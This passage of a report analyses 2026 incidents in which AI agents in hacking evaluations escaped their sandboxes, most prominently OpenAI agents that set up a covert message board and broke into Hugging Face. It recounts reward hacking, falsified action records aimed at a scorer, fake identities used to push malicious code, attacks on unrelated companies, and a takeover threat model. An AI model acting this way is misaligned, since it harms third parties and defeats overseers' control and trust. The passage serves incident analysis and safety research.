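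In one example from the same account, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes. If the operator did nothing but review, one person could supervise roughly 18 to 30 such agents (360 minutes ÷ 20 = 18, and 60 minutes ÷ 2 = 30).

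In practice the number was probably lower. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so someone had to check its output. Better models may need less checking. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing operations in which agents did nearly all the work and people mostly chose targets and reviewed the results.

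Agents also work fast. At the peak of the 2025 campaign, Claude made several requests per second. In one 2026 case, hackers using Claude went from a single stolen credential to full administrative control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, agents collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. The attack may already be over by the time a defender responds to a weekend alert on Monday morning.

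Agents can also make many attempts. Once GTG-50020 had found one method that worked, it repeated it with small adjustments against all of its roughly thirty targets. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of thirty succeeds is then 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, because companies use much of the same software and a defence that stops an attack at one will often stop it at another. Targeting many companies is also more useful to criminals who will accept any victim than to an attacker who wants one developer's weights, although that attacker can try many routes into the same company, including through its suppliers.

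Cheap AI labour also widens the range of people who can attack. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the ability to organise the AI's work, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. A Chinese-speaking espionage group described in its September report targeted about fifty organisations and searched for new software vulnerabilities around the clock. At least two of the group's operators were undergraduates. So a developer can no longer infer from the quality of an attack that a state is behind it. This is another problem for MAIM, because a government can't deter sabotage without knowing whom to threaten.

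Almost all of this evidence comes from one company, which sees only the use of its own models and chooses which cases to publish. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own hardware don't appear in it.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though AI companies had reported other breaches. In early 2023, an intruder got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details from employees' discussions of their work. The New York Times, which revealed the break-in in 2024, reported that the intruder had not reached the systems where OpenAI keeps and builds its models. Weights have leaked without a break-in, as when somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online in 2023, soon after Meta had begun sharing it with approved researchers.

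The 2026 cases give no reason to revise the finding. Ding took chip and software designs. The intrusion at Hugging Face reached internal datasets and credentials, and GTG-50020 never got the model it was looking for.

The lack of reported thefts of frontier models is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may not know that its model has been stolen, and a company that does know may prefer to keep quiet. The lack of reports is better evidence that criminals haven't stolen a model than that states haven't. An extortionist has to tell at least the victim, and a seller has to tell buyers, so word of the theft would probably get out. An intelligence agency that had copied a model would have good reason to keep it secret.

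## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

No person ordered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an attack without authorisation. Both companies have published detailed accounts, and outside researchers have published a third. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days at OpenAI's offices, tens of thousands of the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three accounts agree on most of what happened but differ somewhat on why the agents did it.

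### The test and the missing safeguards

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent gets software with a known weakness and must turn it into a working attack. The agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents were instructed to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other route would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to work for days.

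Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The rest ran on a research model of similar size that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack to the research model.

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, so it ran them without many of the safeguards that its customers' models have. It turned off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous hacking requests, and made the models less likely to refuse. The automatic monitors that scanned agents' reasoning for signs of trouble covered much of OpenAI's other work but not these evaluations.

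That left isolation as the main protection. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct connection to the internet and no approved way to contact the others. But the agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them all use one internal service that supplied software packages. This service could reach the internet.

### The message board

Agents had already misused the package service. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on it that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this one and began leaving their own, which turned the service into an unsanctioned message board.

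OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw an agent using the board in late May, along with instances of forbidden internet access. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff traced an alert on 27 June to agents that were using the board to move through the network, and decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked the package service offline. OpenAI erased the board by chance when it rebuilt the service, but the leaders handling the outage did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI allowed the hacking tests to resume on 7 July.

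The agents were communicating again within about a day. Late on 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the new board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One agent with an unusually large budget sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents risked failing their own task, or gave up on it, to learn something that would help the others.

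The agents duplicated each other's work, jammed shared tools and spread false theories, and one complained that others had "ignored our pause requests". Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran. They also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

The board mattered because OpenAI had planned for agents working alone. Hundreds of other agents could use a password or flaw that one agent had found, even after that agent's run had ended. A sandbox that can contain one agent making a limited number of attempts may not contain a thousand agents that save and share what they find.

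The agents reached the internet through the package service on 8 July and exploited several previously unknown flaws in that service over the following days. On 9 July they took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was using for a similar hacking test. This gave them a base outside OpenAI, although Modal's own platform remained secure. According to OpenAI, its agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. The agents only read data in two of them.

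### The intrusion of 11 to 13 July

Agents started looking for Hugging Face credentials on 9 July because they thought the company might host material related to their test. The next day, one of them found 14 working credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

In the early hours of 11 July, the same agent found a previously unknown flaw in how Hugging Face processed datasets and used it to get credentials for the company's production systems, which run its live service. About a fifth of the agents on the board were involved in the attack at that point, and the share rose to more than nine-tenths as word of the discovery spread. That afternoon, an agent exploited another flaw to run its own commands on a production server. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's clusters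 (groups of machines managed together).

About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 production servers that process datasets for the site, and gained complete control of at least one machine. They collected credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts, databases and staff messaging system, and downloaded four private source code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

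The attack had lost most of its force before Hugging Face stopped it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. By early that day, the eleven agents that did most to coordinate the attack were no longer running. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended these runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, which is weak evidence that it could have stopped the attack at full strength.

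Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models, datasets or hosted applications, and confirmed that its published software was clean. The agents added a draft change to one private code repository, but it never became part of the company's software. According to the reconstruction that Schneier quotes, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test, so they did not reach any customer's private model weights. The only customer records they read were technical data about searches.

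The breach of confidentiality was more serious than the breach of integrity. The agents copied some private test data into public datasets, where outsiders might have found it. They could also have used the source code and credentials for a much more damaging attack. Hugging Face's first statement described a narrower breach, but the company had not yet finished its assessment.

### How the two companies found out

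Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and this system linked several signals that pointed to an intrusion. The company then tried to analyse the attacker's logs with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained many real attack commands and the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The work took hours rather than the usual days, and none of the attack data or stolen credentials had to leave the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an attack. It says this isn't an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and OpenAI has since admitted it to a programme that gives trusted security teams wider access. But in this episode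 Hugging Face had fewer options than its attacker, because the safeguards on commercial models hindered its response and OpenAI had turned off the corresponding safeguards for its own agents.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, but did not yet know whose agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.

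On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual use of credentials in its research systems, which its agents had by then penetrated further. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. OpenAI announced this publicly on 21 July, ten days after its agents had first run commands on a Hugging Face server.

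Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". It was unclear at the time whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier asks why prosecutors are not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988. One difficulty with a prosecution is that such cases usually depend on intent, and OpenAI did not intend the break-in.

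Schneier also argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. For five days after the disclosure, the public could not tell whether the attack was deliberate. If AI agents from a rival country had attacked a frontier developer, the developer's government might have mistaken an accident for sabotage.

### What were the agents after?

OpenAI's first explanation was that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion from its logs and described the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's answers. The agents' own messages and reasoning suggest a stranger explanation.

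Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But by then some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag and fail any agent that had cheated. Over the next few days, the agents put most of their effort into making a cheat look legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find the scorer's code there, or records of earlier attempts at the test that would show how the scorer worked.

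The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks without the attack.

Wijk and colleagues used AI to examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 were looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. Around 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, and roughly 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

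OpenAI still emphasises the agents' search for solutions. In August it said that their attempts to cheat by looking up answers were a primary driver of the incident, although it also said that worries about the scorer kept them going. METR and Redwood Research told Fortune that the scorer was the more important factor (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Cotra likewise told Axios that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

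The agents could already produce the flags two days before they broke into Hugging Face, which favours the scorer explanation. But the two motives overlap, because an agent that expects the scorer to check for cheating could use a genuine worked solution even if it already has the flag. The attack is a case of reward hacking under either motive.

### Hard tasks and bad lessons

Reward hacking is common in AI systems and usually much less dramatic. A typical example is a model looking up an answer on a public website. OpenAI says the reward hacking went so much further this time partly because the test was difficult.

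ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47).

Some of these tasks may have no solution, because not every known weakness can be turned into a working attack. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks in the test are impossible. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that its models had solved 78 per cent of them at least once. The estimate may be too high, or some of the earlier successes may also have been cheats, which the scorer would not have caught. Either way, many agents believed that their task was impossible, and the instructions gave them an incentive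 to keep trying.

The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to explore its sandbox and end up on the board. An agent with a small budget would usually have used it up before finding anything. OpenAI used large budgets to measure the models' full ability, which also gave the agents more time to misbehave.

Training probably contributed as well. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found cases in which it had rewarded the behaviour that later led to the break-in. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it into its answer and earned a high reward. During one of the training runs that produced the model, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment. OpenAI says this may have made the model more inclined to do the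 same in the test. That seems likely, but OpenAI has not trained a comparable model without these rewards to see whether it behaves better.

OpenAI also traces the message board to training. It teaches its models to work together through an approved tool, and believes some of them generalised this to situations where they did not have the tool. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, became more frequent over the same training run.

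### Did the agents know that they were out of bounds?

The agents generally understood that attacking Hugging Face was not part of their task. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, agents often said so in their reasoning, and the researchers found no agent that concluded the attack was allowed. One agent noted that breaking into outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

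Messages from other agents could lead a hesitant agent to continue. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought it shouldn't harm real systems. Another agent then posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and carried on, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

Ethical objections had some effect. A few agents refused to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical". When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea because it amounted to manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. Between three and six agents in all the transcripts considered telling a human what was going on, and none did.

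David Thorstad is doubtful about severe misalignment partly because language models understand moral reasons well. Many of these agents could state the moral objection, but it seldom changed what they did, which weakens this argument for expecting restraint from AI agents.

The agents also had aims beyond the original test. Sixty-six agents in the sample of 100 were interested in getting credentials or infrastructure that the group could share, 44 were partly just exploring, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Some could not explain how breaking into Hugging Face would help with their own task and hoped to find something useful. This resembles, in a modest form, what Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals predicts, because access and credentials are useful for many purposes. But the agents gathered access to cheat on a test, and Wijk and colleagues' account of their motives includes no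 plan to survive beyond it or to take over anything for its own sake.

### Would the usual safeguards have prevented it?

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model breaks into off-limits systems while it takes ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when models have the same setup that customers get. That setup includes a system prompt (standing instructions on how to behave) and a harness (the software through which the model acts).

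That is a large effect for a change made without retraining the model, and it suggests that the agents' behaviour depended heavily on what they had been told. But OpenAI describes its experiments as preliminary and says only that the change "can" produce a reduction of that size, which may not be typical.

A hundredfold reduction might also be too small for a test on this scale. If it had applied equally to the 700 agents that took part, about seven would still have joined the attack. Seven agents would probably have done much less damage, and might never have formed a group. Still, a single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first flaw in Hugging Face's systems. When a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once, at least one is likely to misbehave, even if misbehaviour is rare.

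OpenAI also tested its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they go ahead, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. The company says the reasoning monitor it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These results are encouraging, but they benefit from hindsight because OpenAI improved its monitoring by studying this incident. An alert also helps only if staff then stop the agents, which they did not do on 27 June.

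Developers can't solve the problem by leaving every safeguard on, because a test of what a model could do for a determined attacker has to remove the protections that such an attacker might get around. These tests will therefore often involve capable agents with few restraints, and the safety of the tests will depend on how well the agents are isolated.

### The outside investigation and its critics

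OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues far more access than outsiders normally get. It shared the agents' unredacted reasoning, answered their questions and twice invited them back when their data proved incomplete. They estimate that the transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. They took no payment but used around $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

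OpenAI, however, limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. They also had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. Their evidence on motive is independent of OpenAI's analysis, but nobody outside the company has confirmed its claims about training or the hundredfold reduction. Forlini points out that OpenAI has also not published the exact prompt it gave the agents.

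OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Critics have replied that an investigation is not independent if its subject can edit the result and decide whether to invite anyone back. The investigators acknowledge part of this problem. They say the risk of discouraging other companies from letting investigators in affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

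Another objection concerns the investigators' use of AI. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model's safeguards hindered them at first, much as other models' safeguards had hindered Hugging Face, until OpenAI provided a version without them. In *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) argues that the investigation was a real-world test of the idea that humanity can use AI to counter a rogue AI, and that the idea "came up short".

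That verdict seems too harsh, since three people could not have produced anything comparable in six days without AI. But the investigators report that their analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators cannot rule out that the model deliberately misled them. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions, mainly to fool the automatic scorer.

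For example, an AI that summarised the draft change to Hugging Face's private code did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The agent had submitted the change with stolen credentials and labelled it a harmless diagnostic. The investigators asked a second AI to review the case, and it suggested that the first AI might have made the behaviour sound too alarming, partly because the other agents on the board had approved it.

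## Do agents single out AI developers or attack whatever helps them?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so because they expected to learn about their test there. In the weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed that agents in hacking tests had acted against other real organisations. A security company reported a milder case involving a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Most of these agents had no particular reason to look for an AI company, so their choice of targets is a useful comparison.

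### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

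In each case the task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent breaks into a simulated target to retrieve a flag. Irregular, a company that runs such tests for several developers, built all the exercises. The agents were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so they could get online without breaking out of the test environment.

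In the incident Anthropic considers the most serious in its effects, the fictional target of an exercise shared its name with a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked it. The model took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour before the registry removed it. One belonged to a security company that the model had no information about when it published the package. The model used that company's credentials to enter a live database.

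The third incident involved an internal research model whose simulated target shut down automatically partway through the exercise. The model scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into one company's systems, which it mistook for another contestant's target. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

Anthropic (2026) later disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four.

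### Did Claude know that it had left the test?

Anthropic at first attributed the incidents to the models mistaking real systems for part of the simulation. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has since said that it relied too heavily on what the models claimed to believe.

In one of several experiments, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had seen during its attack, one at a time. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the outputs came from real systems. During the attack itself, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

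The researchers also reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, and gave it stronger signs that the internet was real. It then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent. But it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time with or without the stronger signs. It reliably abandoned the original route only after an explicit message from the system that it had reached the public internet. So Mythos 5 could probably have worked out that it was on the real internet, but that possibility had little influence on what it did.

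Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched. It almost never questioned this assumption. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model became much less likely to continue.

The research model seemed more concerned about whether the internet was real, and spent a long time testing this before wrongly concluding that it was a replica. Its decision to stop may have been luck. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If every ten actions gave it an independent chance to stop at that rate, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions (1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 0.49), but if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop.

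### The same fault at other developers

Meta confirmed on 5 August that an error by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the victim's internal systems.

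Meta did not name the victim, and *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) described Meta's statement as brief and vague. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask about Meta's containment, monitoring and process for authorising tests with weaker safeguards. Without those details, outsiders can't tell why the model attacked this company or whether it had identified the company as real.

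OpenAI (2026) disclosed an incident much like the Opus 4.7 one. The name of a fictional target in an Irregular exercise matched a real web address, and an OpenAI model broke into the site. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation, but Anthropic has since retracted a similar claim about its own models.

Willison (2026) adds a case from Google. In May, also during a test that Irregular ran, Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems and ended each intrusion after determining that the company was real. Google knew about this in July but confirmed it only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

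Irregular's test environments were involved in every case from Anthropic, Meta and Google, and in OpenAI's matching-name case, so these incidents are not independent evidence of how often agents attack real organisations. This overlap is a better reason for caution than some commentators' suspicion, reported by Pinsent Masons in August, that the developers staged a publicity stunt to show off their models. Google's silence is hard to reconcile with that theory.

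### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

AISI's incident had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The agents had to retrieve a flag from a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack skills. AISI had also disabled the developers' classifiers for dangerous hacking requests. Its instructions listed the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several that they were not, but did not cover what the agents were allowed to do on the internet.

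AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, apparently because it wrongly treated the project as connected to the exercise. It created false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept the code. SC Media identifies the project as myNetwork and reports that an outsider warned the maintainer about the malware. The agent then used a second account to try to discredit the outsider. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

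AISI's security team discovered the incident on 28 July, when its monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The evidence is mixed on whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people, and AISI has not reached a conclusion.

Difficulty seems to have contributed to the misbehavior, as it did in OpenAI's test. A mistake in some of AISI's instructions led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. This resembles the OpenAI agents' message board on a much smaller scale. Most of AISI's cases involved a model from a company other than OpenAI.

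### Moonshot's Kimi K3

In the Moonshot case, a model obtained a test's answer key without a break-in. Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity company, was testing the defensive skills of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3. Instead of doing the task, the model found that it could reach the code-hosting site GitHub and downloaded the key, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026).

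Frontier blamed the model's lack of guardrails. AISI, which had written the sandbox software but took no part in the test, blamed the way Frontier had configured the sandbox. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Moonshot did not immediately comment. Both explanations may be partly right, but reading an answer key over an open connection is only cheating. The case is useful here mainly because of what the model searched for.

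| Model | Task | What it reached | How people found out | Did the agent know that it had left the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Irregular capture-the-flag exercise | Unnamed third parties | Anthropic's further search in August | Anthropic has not yet assessed this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Same type of exercise | Company with the fictional target's name | Anthropic's July review | It knew the company was real but assumed it was in scope |
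| Claude Mythos 5 | Same type of exercise | Public software registry, then a security company | Anthropic's July review | It called the internet simulated despite strong evidence |
| Anthropic research model | Same type of exercise | Company at a nearby network address | Anthropic's July review | Not at first; it stopped when it recognised a real company |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular hacking test | Unnamed company | Not stated | Not stated |
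| OpenAI model | Irregular capture-the-flag exercise | Website with the fictional target's name | Irregular's investigation | No, according to OpenAI |
| Google's Gemini | Irregular hacking test | Three companies | Not stated | Eventually; it then stopped |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI cyber range | Open-source project and other outside services | AISI's security monitoring | Unclear |
| Kimi K3 | Frontier's test of defensive skills | Answer key on GitHub, without a break-in | Frontier's own testing | It noticed that it could reach GitHub |

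### Why AI companies turn up among the targets

No agent in the table is known to have chosen a victim because it was an AI company. Two attacked a target because its name matched the one in the exercise, and the research model attacked a company whose systems were near its own target on the network. Mythos 5 reached the security company by accident. Too little is public to say why Meta's and Google's victims were attacked.

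Kimi K3 searched for the test answers and found them on GitHub, while OpenAI's agents looked for test material on Hugging Face.

The known incidents reflect a selection effect, because almost all of them involve agents taking tests designed for AI models. An agent that wants to cheat on such a test will look for the answers, the scoring software or records of earlier attempts. AI developers and researchers produce most of this material and keep it on their own servers or on sites such as Hugging Face. The agent will therefore tend to target AI companies even if it has no interest in them as such, just as an agent cheating on a law exam would probably target the exam board.

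Hugging Face seems to have drawn the same conclusion. According to Willison, the security file on Hugging Face's website now has a note telling AI agents that the CyberGym test is freely available on GitHub, so there is "no need to hack us". Agents given other kinds of work have gone to other sites. OpenAI agents on a web research test used public wikis to exchange messages, and Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website.

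AI companies may also look like more common targets than they are because they detect more of the attacks against them. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but the organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed theirs. Small companies may have suffered other attacks that neither they nor the developers have found.

AI developers are still at risk from agents that attack whatever helps them. These agents often run on a developer's machines, and the developer holds the scorer, the records of earlier runs and the credentials for nearby systems. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own research network before they broke into anything else.

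### A warning about takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, considers it a major warning. She thinks it was more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to an AI takeover. Those hacks typically involved one agent altering a test or opening an answer file, while the attack involved more than a thousand agents working on projects that outlasted any individual agent's run.

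Cotra worries that another jump of similar size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try hard to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. In late August 2026, she expected frontier agents to be capable of this within about six months. The agents could then weaken the systems meant to catch them and recruit newer models. They might gradually gain control of the company as it handed them more of its work, while governments and armed forces also came to depend on AI. She acknowledges that the agents at Hugging Face were not trying very hard to stay hidden or pursue a long-term plan.

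AISI and Anthropic describe their own incidents as extreme persistence on a task. AISI concluded that its agents acted as they did to complete the challenge. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempts to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that momentum plays a part. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped immediately 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40 per cent of the time if it had taken three turns since.

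Persistence explains the Hugging Face attack less well. The agents that sacrificed their own runs to help the others can't have cared only about their own scores. At least a fifth of the agents studied by Wijk and colleagues were interested in altering the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsifications were small trials aimed at the scorer, and the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. So the agents shared an aim that could outlast any one of them, but that aim was still to pass a test.

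Cotra's argument also depends on whether newer models behave worse, but the evidence is mixed. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Anthropic's newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the result may be a poor guide to how they would behave on the real internet.

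### What would tell the two readings apart?

Researchers would learn the most by observing what agents do when their task no longer gives them a reason to attack. They could recreate the message board in a well-isolated setting and convince the agents that the scorer will accept the flags they already have. If the agents are only persistent, they should submit their flags and stop. If they instead keep stolen access, hide it from staff or pass it on to agents whose tasks don't require it, they probably have aims beyond the test.

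The original attack can't settle this, because the agents believed until the end that they still had to fool the scorer. Their interest in Hugging Face fell sharply after they had found little there about the scorer, which fits the persistence reading. But many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, which alone could explain much of the drop.

In a similar test, Anthropic told its research model that it could end the exercise without penalty if a fault made the task impossible. When researchers reran the exercise from the moment the model's target disappeared, the model quit within four turns every time. This is fairly good evidence that the model attacked real companies because it saw no other way to finish, although we can learn little from it about a large group of agents that can influence one another.

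A good result in such an experiment would be weaker evidence than a bad one, because an agent that had long-term aims and suspected researchers were watching would also have a reason to stop.

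## Could today's agents break into a well-defended developer?

Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the agents that reached real organisations during tests in 2026 mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. A frontier developer should be a harder target. The best evidence on whether agents could break into one comes from evaluations of hacking skill. Some test the agent on a single software flaw, some on a whole simulated network, and some on copying a model onto a machine it has broken into. The scores mean little unless the reader knows how much help the agent gets and what counts as success.

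### Exploiting a single flaw

OpenAI's agents were taking the ExploitGym test when they broke into Hugging Face. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 898 tasks, which are built from real software flaws. Of the tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites), and 193 involve the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

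The agent gets a lot of help. It receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default it doesn't get the patch, which would show exactly what was wrong. It has one attempt, lasting up to two hours, to retrieve a flag that it can reach only by running code with permissions it should not have.

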